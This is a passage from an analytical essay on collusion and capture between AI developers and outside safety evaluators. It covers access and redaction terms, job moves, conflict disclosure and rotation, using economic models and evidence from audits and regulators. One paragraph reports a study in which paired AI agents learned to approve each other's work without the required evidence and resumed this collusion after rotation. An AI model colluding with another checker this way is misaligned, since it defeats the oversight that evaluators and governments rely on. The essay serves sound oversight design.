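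Formally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still defended the arrangement, arguing that developers need to be able to share technical details in confidence and that the arrangement let both sides try out methods before a formal oversight relationship existed.

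METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, then tested a closer form of access from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

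A separate investigation that summer, into the attack on Hugging Face, had better terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They state at the start of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Readers of the other report, on the same company that summer, were not told whether the cuts mattered.

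On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will examine models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish one report on whether training rewards subversion, and another on testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

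Apollo's terms, as quoted in thezvi, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls its right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

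Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

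METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities for assessing that run, within the limits of the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.

### Objections and replies

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had been the contact for two outside evaluators, said the company had overpromised in September and was quietly abandoning its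 promise.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can set different terms for each. The second objection matters for collusion because, when each assessor negotiates alone, the developer can offer better terms to whichever one it finds easiest to work with. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether those terms are a reward or reflect a difference in the work.

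OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Transluce said in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and described the pilot as a first step.

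Apollo's right to say what OpenAI withheld improves on the terms of the summer pilot. It gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests, because readers will wonder what the company did not want to show, although they will learn only that something is missing. The right also protects an honest checker from pressure, but a checker that had agreed to be lenient could avoid asking awkward questions and would then have no refusal to report.

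These agreements show that OpenAI has ways to reward or punish its evaluators, but not that it has used them. A company that cared only about protecting trade secrets would ask for many of the same terms. Several facts are also evidence against collusion, such as METR's blunt warning about its own independence and Transluce's refusal of payment.

### What changes when the government pays

A government that hired both contractors could close some of these channels. The developer's contract could specify which models, training records and staff the checker may see, set deadlines for handing them over, and have an official settle disputes. The checker would then not need the developer's goodwill for basic access. Other channels would stay open, mainly because the developer probably has business outside this contract.

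| Channel | What the government can close | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Withholding the project's models and records | Early access to the developer's commercial models |
| Compute | Dependence on the developer's machines, if the government supplies its own | Free credits for the checker's other research |
| Next invitation | The developer's choice of checker for the project | Reviews of the developer's commercial models |
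| Consulting and investment | Nothing, unless the contract bans them | Both, including promises for after the contract ends |
| Shared credit | Joint papers about the project, if the government controls publication | Joint research on other subjects |
| Redaction | Cuts to the report the government receives | Cuts to what the public sees |
| Explanations and contacts | The developer's choice of whom the checker interviews | How much the engineers volunteer, and how they explain it |

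The government could also ban the checker from taking favours or other work from the developer during the contract and for some years afterwards. Such a ban would be easier to enforce for consulting and investment, which leave invoices and share records, than for early access to a new model. It might also discourage good evaluators from bidding, since the few companies that build frontier models are their most likely clients.

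Closing only some of the channels could still save money. If the government could reduce k from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward needed to keep the checker both searching and reporting in the worked example would fall from $70 million to $40 million. Even if the government closed every channel, the reward would have to be at least $30 million to make searching worthwhile for the checker.

Guaranteed access would do less to prevent capture, and might make it worse. A team based in the developer's offices will understand the system much better than one that visits for six days, but it will also have heard far more of the developer's explanations.

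## Do job moves between developer and checker soften the checks?

A job offer is a favour to one person, whereas access and computing time mostly benefit the checking firm. The difference matters because the $70 million reward in the worked example also goes to the firm. The analyst who decides how strongly to word a finding may receive none of it, and may hope to work for the developer one day.

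A job at the developer can be worth a lot of money to an individual evaluator. In an invented example, an evaluator earns $250,000 a year and could earn $1 million a year at the developer, where they would expect to stay for three years. Moving would bring them an extra $2.25 million. If a mild report raises the chance of an offer by ten percentage points, writing one is worth $225,000 to the evaluator, or nearly a year's pay. The developer may pay nothing extra for the mild report if it needed a safety researcher anyway and the evaluator is as good as the other candidates.

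The prospect of a job with the developer can also make an evaluator work harder, because developers employ people to find faults in their own systems and want to hire those who do it best. If documenting a serious flaw raised the evaluator's chance of an offer by 15 percentage points, and a mild report raised it by only 10, documenting the flaw would be worth $112,500 more to the evaluator on average. Whether job prospects soften a check therefore depends on whether the developer rewards finding flaws or leniency when it hires.

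### When an open door can help

Economists call movement between regulators and the firms they regulate the revolving door. Yeon-Koo Che's *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995) models how a government can gain by allowing these moves, even though some regulators will abuse them. One benefit is that regulators who hope for a job in the industry have a reason to learn how it works, which also makes them better regulators. Another is that regulators who can profit from a finding, even by keeping it quiet, have a reason to look for one.

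An example with invented figures shows how this second benefit could arise. A proper search takes $3,000 worth of an inspector's effort, which the government cannot see. It produces proof of a fault one time in ten. In half of those cases, the firm has a suitable job to offer, worth $100,000 to the inspector, who hides the proof and takes the job. In the other half, the firm has no such job and the inspector reports the fault. Searching brings the inspector an average of $5,000 (0.1 × 0.5 × $100,000), more than the $3,000 of effort, so the inspector searches. The government receives proof in five reviews out of 100. If it banned such jobs and paid a flat wage, inspectors would not search and it would receive no proof.

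The government could get proof in all ten cases by paying $100,000 per finding, enough to match the job offer. That would cost an average of $10,000 per review, which the government might not be able to recover by cutting the inspector's basic wage. If inspectors are allowed to take jobs at the firm, the firm pays for the incentive instead.

This argument holds only under four conditions. The government cannot observe inspectors' effort or buy it more cheaply another way. The skills that make a good inspector are also useful to the firm. The firm cannot always find a job for an inspector who has proof, so some findings still reach the government. And a hidden finding does limited damage. AI fits the second condition well, because developers and checkers want much the same people, but it fits the last one badly. In the example, the government tolerates five hidden faults to learn about five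 others, which is a bad trade if any of the hidden five could cause a catastrophe.

A developer might also prefer to hire inspectors who had not looked very hard for problems. The prospect of a job would then lead inspectors to search less, which would remove the main benefit of letting them move to the developer.

### What happened to analysts, examiners and lawyers

Credit ratings provide some of the clearest evidence of leniency. Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and their analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compares departing analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. If every agency raises a company's rating, the company has probably become safer, but if only the departing analyst's agency does, the coming job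 is a more likely explanation.

A study of credit rating analysts found that they inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved. They did not appear to inflate other companies' ratings, so they were probably not just generous raters in general. Market measures of credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative. The study cannot establish motives. An analyst might have joined a company because he sincerely thought too highly of it, which would be closer to capture than to collusion, but investors who relied on the rating would have been misled either way.

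Patent examiners show a similar pattern. They decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and some later join the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The leniency was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting, so shared technical interests are unlikely to explain it. The agency also issued weaker patents as a result, judging by how often later patents cited them.

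Evidence from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on financial markets, mostly links job moves to tougher enforcement. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Their measures of toughness included the share of losses the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, lawyers who later moved to private law firms had been associated with tougher enforcement, as one would expect if they were trying to show their skill. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

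This study has weaknesses as evidence for allowing job moves. The lawyers who left may have been more capable to begin with, and would then have got tough results even without the prospect of a new job. The data also cover only cases that the SEC brought, so they cannot show whether lawyers quietly chose not to pursue others.

These results probably differ because the new employers wanted different things. A rated company gains directly from a generous rating, and a patent firm gains directly from a granted application. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC has more use for a lawyer known for winning, a reputation that lawyers can build publicly in court.

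An AI developer resembles the rated company because it is both the company being checked and a possible employer of the checker. It also resembles the law firm because it needs people who are good at finding faults. But an evaluator can prove that skill to the developer in private, even if its public report is mild. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it gave the company a full report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public received a version from which Anthropic had cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

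An ambitious evaluator might therefore search hard, show the developer every finding and soften the report to the government. The developer would then have to pay the evaluator more not to search, but less to hide a finding. No study of AI evaluators has tested this, but the reasoning suggests that the result for SEC lawyers, who proved themselves in open court, may not apply to AI evaluators.

### How evaluators handle it in 2026

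Developers can now closely observe the people who check them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This arrangement is good for the quality of the checks, but it also lets Anthropic assess the six as potential hires, even if nobody intends that.

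Friendships between the checker's staff and the developer's staff also make it harder to tell when a conversation about work becomes a conversation about a job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI laboratories. SE Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. This may be right about the accounting rules, but friendships are weaker evidence of bias than a job offer, and METR disclosed them voluntarily.

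*AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* is a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. It bars the developer from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances, and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist that evaluators complete includes a question on whether anyone working on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.

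Bak-Coleman's objection to this question applies to past consulting, recent jobs and pending offers. Someone who left the developer on Friday and joined the checker on Monday could truthfully answer "no". Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts might still cover a pending offer, but the evaluator decides what counts, whereas a specific question would require an answer.

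Bak-Coleman's most striking example comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. He says one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the assessment still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He cites the disclosures in METR's report, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks itself. "No" was also a correct answer to the question that AEF-1 asks, so the fault he found is mainly in the standard.

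Whether the evaluator should have stayed on the assessment is a separate matter. METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's conflict policy. Staff write down the full conflict and what the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less. Reasonable outsiders could disagree on the answer when the person was negotiating a job with the company under review, particularly if that person had a large part in the conclusions.

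Disclosure also helps less when readers cannot check the evidence. They know they should perhaps discount the report a little, but they cannot redo the analysis to see by how much. In this case METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that best informed those conclusions.

The findings do not look especially soft. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A team that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have left out the point about the threshold.

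However, it is hard to say which findings would have pleased Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors may welcome news of faster research, even if safety researchers do not. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

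Bak-Coleman's other METR example is a researcher who moved there from OpenAI and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI among others. Bak-Coleman says the report's AEF-1 checklist did not show the earlier job. A past job can't be a reward for a later report, but the researcher might own shares in OpenAI, want to return, or feel protective of work done there. He might equally be tougher than an outsider because he knows where the problems are. Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that either person softened anything. His broader complaint is that staff move so freely between AI companies, charities and evaluators that the public has little reason to believe the evaluators are independent.

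### What the remedies cost in recruits

Every rule against job moves makes checking a less attractive career, and the people it drives away may be the ones a government most needs. We can compare the main options using the example of the evaluator who earns $250,000 and for whom a mild report is worth $225,000.

Brundage and colleagues ask for cooling-off periods for moves in either direction between developer and checker. Some of these co-authors are staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so the rule would apply to them. Suppose that evaluators may not join a developer within a year of checking it, and that half of all offers would lapse in that time. The value of a mild report then falls from $225,000 to $112,500.

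An evaluator who would otherwise have moved to the developer immediately loses $750,000 in pay. If one in five evaluators would have made that move each year, a new recruit can expect to lose about $150,000 a year. The checker would have to raise salaries by roughly that much to stay as attractive to recruits, which would cost $3 million a year for a team of 20. That is a lot for a charity, but not for a government that already spends $10 million on each review.

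The ban would restrict evaluators less if it covered only the developer they had checked, because rival developers could still hire them for their skill. The credit analysts favoured only their actual future employers, which supports a narrow ban. But the patent examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them, so a narrow ban could leave some leniency in place. Even narrow bans could rule out most jobs in an industry with few employers, since someone who had checked three of five leading developers within a year could join only the other two. A checker could avoid this by keeping each person on one developer, but those people would then spend longer with the same engineers, which makes capture more likely.

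If people who come from a developer must stay off their old employer's case for a year, they lose much of what makes them useful, because their knowledge of its models quickly goes out of date. The rules of two American heart associations, as Bak-Coleman describes them, offer a compromise. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A former OpenAI engineer could likewise suggest where to look and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

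US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked at the firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. Extending this rule to ordinary AI evaluators would be a mistake, because a developer could then get rid of a tough checker by hiring one of its staff. US procurement law also restricts officials who join contractors.

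**Recusal during job talks.** An evaluator who is discussing a job with the developer can step away from the review until the talks end. This deters hardly any recruits, since nobody has to give up a career move. Anthropic supplied METR with data for its assessment over about 11 weeks, and most job negotiations can wait that long. But talks can begin with a friendly remark that nobody reports. A government could require both contractors to report any approach, so that hiding one would require both to stay silent.

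The developer could also use recusal to remove people from the review. If it made an attractive offer to the most persistent member of a team of six, the checker would lose a sixth of its team and perhaps much more of its expertise. The developer's contract should therefore forbid it to approach anyone on the team until the report is finished. Evaluators could still be allowed to approach the developer first, provided they then leave the review.

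**Sale of equity.** An evaluator with $2 million of the developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a bad report lowered their value by 5 per cent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Selling the shares removes this motive completely without preventing anyone from changing jobs later. But having to sell may deter developers' staff from joining the contractor, because they often receive much of their pay in shares and may expect the shares to rise. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell. US federal officials who have to sell investments because of a conflict of interest can defer the capital gains tax, and a public AI project could seek similar relief for its contractors' staff. Selling current shares does not affect any shares that the developer might offer with a future job.

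The checker can defer part of each salary and cancel it if the person joins the developer too soon. If an evaluator had $300,000 at stake, their gain from moving would fall from $2.25 million to $1.95 million, and the value to them of writing a mild report would fall to $195,000. That is a small improvement, and the developer could undo it with a signing bonus. Recruits with a mortgage may also prefer a job that pays them in full now. Deferred pay would work better for people whose outside offers are only slightly higher than their salaries.

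**Higher wages** are the only remedy on the list that attracts recruits. Raising the evaluator's salary to $600,000 would cut the gain from a job move to $1.2 million and the value of a mild report to $120,000, which is close to the effect of the cooling-off period. The raise would cost $7 million a year for a team of 20. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. METR depends on donations, so it may find developers' salaries especially hard to match.

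Even a government probably cannot match a developer that pays in fast-rising shares, but it may not have to. Some evaluators already accept lower pay because they care about the work, and for them a smaller gap could be enough. Part of the higher wage could also compensate staff for a cooling-off period. If a government paid $400,000 and required a one-year wait, the evaluator in the example would gain $1.8 million by moving. If half of the offers lapsed during the wait, a mild report would be worth $90,000 to the evaluator. That is less than it would be worth under the $600,000 salary alone, and the government would achieve it at under half the cost.

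## Does rotating the checker break up a long-running deal?

Cooling-off periods and rules on job talks apply to people who might leave the checker, but most of its staff will stay and may review the same developer year after year. Rotation means replacing those people, or the whole firm, after a fixed or random period, so that the developer and the checker do not deal with each other long enough to trade favours.

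In a secret deal, the checker usually has to hide the finding before it gets its reward. Once the report has reached the government, the developer could withhold that reward. No court will enforce the deal, so the developer's main reason to keep its word is the prospect of dealing with the checker again. Tirole suggests that in shorter relationships, a sense of honour or the fear of hurting someone face to face can also lead people to keep such deals.

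Long relationships normally help an employer, who can judge more clearly from several years of results how hard a contractor works. Tirole argues that a long relationship also helps a supervisor and an agent enforce a deal against the employer, so an organisation may prefer to keep their relationship short. His examples are consulting firms, the anonymous referees of academic journals, and French civil servants who move between organisations. He concedes that consultants are expensive and often see less of what goes on inside the organisation.

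In *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, Martimort (1999) treats repeated dealings between a regulator and an interest group as the source of capture. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) say in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that his model is meant to explain why regulation becomes less efficient over time.

### When a secret deal enforces itself

Suppose the checker has just hidden a finding that would have cost the developer D. The developer must decide whether to deliver the promised favour, which costs b. If it refuses, it saves b, but the checker will report every later finding. If it delivers the favour, the deal continues, and each later finding costs it b instead of D. If each review has a chance π of producing a finding, the deal saves the developer an average of π × (D − b) per review.

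Later savings count for less than money today. Let δ be the weight the developer gives to the next review compared with this one. The review after that has a weight of δ², and so on, and all the future weights add up to δ ÷ (1 − δ). The developer will therefore keep its promise only if

b ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × π × (D − b)

In the worked example, D is $100 million and π is 0.1. Ignoring the cost of searching for now, suppose the government pays $20 million for a finding, half of what a collusion-proof contract requires. Since k is 0.4, the developer must spend at least $50 million on favours to match that reward. Each hidden finding then saves it a net $50 million, or $5 million per review on average. If δ is 0.95, the weights on future reviews add up to 19, so continuing the deal is worth 19 × $5 million = $95 million to the developer. This exceeds the $50 million favour, so the developer pays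 it and the collusion holds.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance after each review that the government replaces the checker, and that replacement ends the deal. The weight on the next review falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the deal is worth only about $29 million. The developer would rather keep its $50 million. The checker foresees this, so it reports the finding and takes the government's $20 million. With these figures, any replacement chance above about 4 per cent would break the deal.

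Rotation can therefore replace part of the reward. The $40 million reward assumed that the developer could commit to paying as much as D. If the developer can only make promises that it will later want to keep, the largest favour it can credibly promise without rotation is about $66 million, which the checker values at $26 million. With the 10 per cent chance of replacement, those figures fall to $37 million and $15 million, so a $15 million reward would be just enough to make the checker report what it has found.

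The same amount of rotation does very little against a deal not to search. In the earlier example, with a $40 million reward, favours costing $2.5 million per review were enough to stop the search and left the developer $7.5 million better off on average each time. With a 10 per cent chance of replacement, the continuing deal is still worth about $44 million to the developer, far more than the $2.5 million it has to pay. The government would have to replace the checker after roughly three reviews in four to break this deal.

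Collusion also depends on whether the developer knows what the checker found. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the developer doesn't know, so it has to reward every clean report, including the honest ones. With the figures above, the largest reward it could credibly promise for a clean report is δ × π × D, or $9.5 million. The checker would value that at $3.8 million, much less than the $20 million it could earn by reporting a finding. A government could therefore make it harder for the developer to pay the checker to hide a finding by letting the checker run its tests on machines that the developer cannot see. But $9.5 million is still more than enough to pay the checker not to search.

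### How a deal survives a change of checker

The calculation assumed one review a year and a successor who knew nothing of the deal. The table shows the results when those assumptions change. In each case the favour costs $50 million, and the deal holds if continuing it is worth more than that.

| Arrangement | Value of keeping the deal going | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One checker, one review a year | $95M | Yes |
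| One review a year, 10% chance of replacement after each | $29M | No |
| One review a year, 10% chance of replacement, but eight successors in ten take over the deal | $67M | Yes |
| Two firms taking turns, one review a year | $46M | No |
| One checker, four reviews a year | $387M | Yes |
| Four reviews a year, 10% chance of replacement after each | $40M | No |
| Four firms taking turns, four reviews a year | $95M | Yes |

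Frequent reviews make a deal easier to sustain because the developer and the checker can reward or punish each other sooner. De Chiara and Schwarz note that capture has been found in industries where firms and officials meet often. In the patent study, for example, at least six law firms each filed more than 10,000 applications over 15 years. AI developers release new model versions several times a year, so a checker may deal with a developer more often than an auditor deals with a client.

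A small pool of checkers also makes rotation less effective. If four firms take turns at quarterly reviews, each returns to the same developer once a year and can resume its old deal. Breaking the deal in the example would take eight firms, and there are probably not eight organisations that can test frontier AI in depth. The table also covers only the case where each firm's deal is separate. If all the firms would stop cooperating once the developer had cheated any one of them, rotation would not weaken the deal at all.

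A successor can also inherit the deal. De Chiara and Schwarz study the fastest possible rotation, in which every inspector serves for a single period. They find that the firm cannot buy silence by promising a hidden bribe. The next inspector will never know whether the firm paid, so the firm loses nothing by breaking its promise, and nobody believes it. However, the firm can still reward silence with jobs. When it hires a lenient inspector on good terms, later inspectors can see that leniency was rewarded, even if they have never spoken to their predecessor.

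An AI developer can offer several favours that are as visible as a job. For example, OpenAI has four embedded evaluators, and every other evaluator will be able to see which ones it invites back. If De Chiara and Schwarz are right, rotation will work better against hidden favours, such as free computing credits or overpriced consulting, than against public ones.

As a remedy, De Chiara and Schwarz propose letting inspectors join the firm only if they reported evidence against it. This suits a regulator whose inspectors often find something. In the worked example, an honest AI checker finds nothing in nine reviews out of ten, so the rule would bar most honest checkers from jobs at the developer. De Chiara and Schwarz also warn that a firm that can influence its own safety might invest less in it so that it could hire inspectors more often.

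Hidden bribes can survive rotation if inspectors tell their successors whether the firm paid. In the model, this works only if sending the message has no downside, but a real message could leak. That risk would probably discourage inspectors at rival checking firms from telling each other. Staff within one firm, however, routinely hand over files and talk about clients, so a new team leader could easily learn what the developer expects and what it gives in return.

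### What happened when experimenters rotated officials

The best-known test of rotation is a bribery game that students played at the University of Bonn in 1999. The German government had recently ordered regular staff rotation in offices at risk of corruption. Abbink described the experiment in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and published the journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, in 2004.

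One player acted as a firm and another as an official, although the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer up to nine talers, the game's currency, to the official, who received triple the amount if she accepted. She then chose between an honest decision and one that favoured the firm. Favouring the firm earned it 20 extra talers, cost the official six and took three from each of the 16 other people in the room. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

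Abbink compared 54 players whose partners changed every round with 18 pairs from an earlier experiment who stayed together throughout. With rotation, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, a drop of 44 per cent. Officials favoured the firm in 14.3 per cent of rounds instead of 43.3 per cent, a drop of two thirds. Officials who had received an offer were also less likely to return the favour.

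The fixed pairs colluded in 43 per cent of rounds even though they knew the game would end after 30, which matters for the design of rotation. In theory, a known last round should prevent this kind of deal. Nobody has a reason to return a favour in round 30, so nobody has a reason to offer one. That makes round 29 effectively the last round, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. Tirole cites work by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom and others that offers an explanation. If each side thinks the other might be someone who returns favours, both can gain by cooperating for a while.

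The experiment probably shows rotation at its best. Abbink re-matched the players within groups of only three firms and three officials, but he did not tell them this, and they could not recognise one another. AI evaluators know which developer they are dealing with, and often know its staff by name. Each new official in the game was also as good at the job as the previous one, so the experiment left out the expertise that is lost through rotation.

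In later experiments, rotation also changed what officials did, but its effect on the people bribing them was less clear. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries more often took the bribe without returning the favour when they faced strangers. German firms responded by bribing less often and paying less. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour for a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

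*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) tested rotation on pairs of AI agents that checked each other's work and had learned to approve it without the required evidence. Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer running on a different model. While the reward for approving work continued, the pairs colluded again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. When Cahyono instead used a fresh copy of the same model and stopped the reward, the newcomers never approved unverified work. These results concern language models, not firms, but they fit the theory that replacing a partner achieves little if the newcomer faces the same reward.

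### What rotation did for company audits

Company auditors have a much longer record of rotation. Since 2016, EU law has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, although member states may allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it appoints joint auditors. US law lets a company keep the same firm indefinitely, but the partner who leads the audit must step down after five years. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a company pays its own auditor, so rotation also removes the auditor's hope of keeping a client, a motive the model above doesn't include.

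Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, normally after nine years. In a 2015 study of the costs, Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues found that new audit firms worked about 17 per cent more hours than usual in their first year and charged 16 per cent less, but higher fees in later years more than made up for the discount. The quality of the audited profit figures was also lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. The researchers measured quality indirectly, using accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better.

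A second Italian study, by Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta in 2016, found that auditors became more cautious in the last three years before they had to leave. They may have stopped trying to keep the client, or they may have worried about what the next firm would find. Either way, the benefit of Italian rotation seems to have come at the end of each term and the drawbacks at the beginning.

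Evidence from Spain was less favourable. Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues reported in 2009 that auditors were no more willing under a rotation law than after its repeal to warn that a troubled company might fail. Spain repealed the law before it had forced any company to change auditor, so the study tested only the effect of expecting rotation.

China requires the individual auditors who sign a company's accounts to rotate after five years. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied records of the corrections that auditors demanded before companies published their accounts. Auditors demanded corrections more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. These records are unusually direct evidence because the public normally sees only the corrected accounts.

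Studies of American audit partners have found smaller effects or none. Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans (2017) found that companies discovered and announced more past errors after a new partner took over, but not that new errors became less common. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) used data from the American audit regulator on a much larger set of companies. On average, they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's term, and little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look.

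There may have been little collusion in American audits for rotation to break. Or partner rotation may leave the important relationship intact, because the firm keeps the client and the departing partner can brief the next one. Both could be true. None of these studies observed collusion directly, so they cannot show how often rotation ended a deal. But they do show that new auditors need time to learn, and that auditors tend to be more careful when they expect a successor to review the same accounts.

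### Inspectors who live near the plant

US nuclear inspectors work in conditions closer to an embedded AI evaluator's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating power station. They work there every day and can walk into the control room unannounced. The commission limits their stay at one site to seven years to protect their objectivity.

Seven years is a long term by the model's standards. If contractors ignore the theoretical problem of the last round, as Abbink's students did, and there are four reviews a year, a term must be shorter than three years to prevent the example deal from the start. With a seven-year term, the deal could last for roughly the first four years. The commission evidently thinks that knowledge of a complicated plant is worth some of that risk.

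The nuclear regulator can accept the risk partly because the seven-year limit on an inspector's time at a site is not its only protection. Resident inspectors are salaried federal employees, and specialists from regional offices also inspect the plants. The owner of a power station has no computing credits or early model access to offer them. An evaluation firm that depends on developers for its other work might need a shorter limit. Nobody seems to have measured how nuclear inspectors' findings change over their years at a site, so the seven-year rule reflects a judgement about the balance rather than evidence that it is right.

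### What to rotate, and when

A government that rotates checkers loses some of their experience, and has to weigh that loss against the chance of preventing collusion. Suppose a newcomer can prove the fault in 30 per cent of unsafe systems, compared with 50 per cent for an experienced checker. Since one system in five is unsafe, newcomers would miss 4 more unsafe systems in every 100 reviews. An experienced checker that colluded and hid every fault it could prove would conceal 10. Replacing the checker after every review would therefore make sense only if it had at least a 40 per cent chance of preventing such a deal. With a 10 per cent chance of replacement after each review and a learning period of three reviews, newcomers would carry out 27 per cent of the reviews, and the break-even chance would be about 11 per cent.

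New staff also depend more on the developer to explain its systems. They have no old friendships to protect, but they cannot yet tell a good explanation from a bad one. Rotation may therefore replace influence through friendship with influence through explanations, especially if the developer runs the newcomers' training.

Changing the firm is the stronger measure against favours that benefit the firm, such as access and computing time. It also disrupts the work most, and the small number of capable firms limits how often it can help. After leaving the public project, a firm may look for commercial work from the same developer, and it could start trying to please the developer before its contract ends. A government that rotates firms would need to ban such work for some time afterwards, or rotation would create a new motive for leniency.

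Changing only the people costs less, since the firm keeps its tools and files. It is probably the better remedy for capture, which depends on habits and friendships. A new team leader who has not heard two years of reassuring explanations may take an odd result more seriously. But the firm still wants the developer's favour, and its managers can choose a successor who understands this.

With a fixed end date, both sides know when their dealings will stop, and the Italian and Chinese results suggest that this makes checkers stricter near the end. But the developer can also plan around the date, and could delay a risky model until an experienced team has left and newcomers have arrived.

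Replacing checkers at random dates prevents such planning but wastes more of what they have learned. With a 10 per cent chance of replacement after each review, 27 per cent of checkers would leave within three reviews, just as they were becoming useful, while 35 per cent would stay for more than ten. A government could set a minimum and a maximum term and choose each checker's end date at random between them. Assigning checkers to reviews at random, which the next section considers, would add uncertainty.

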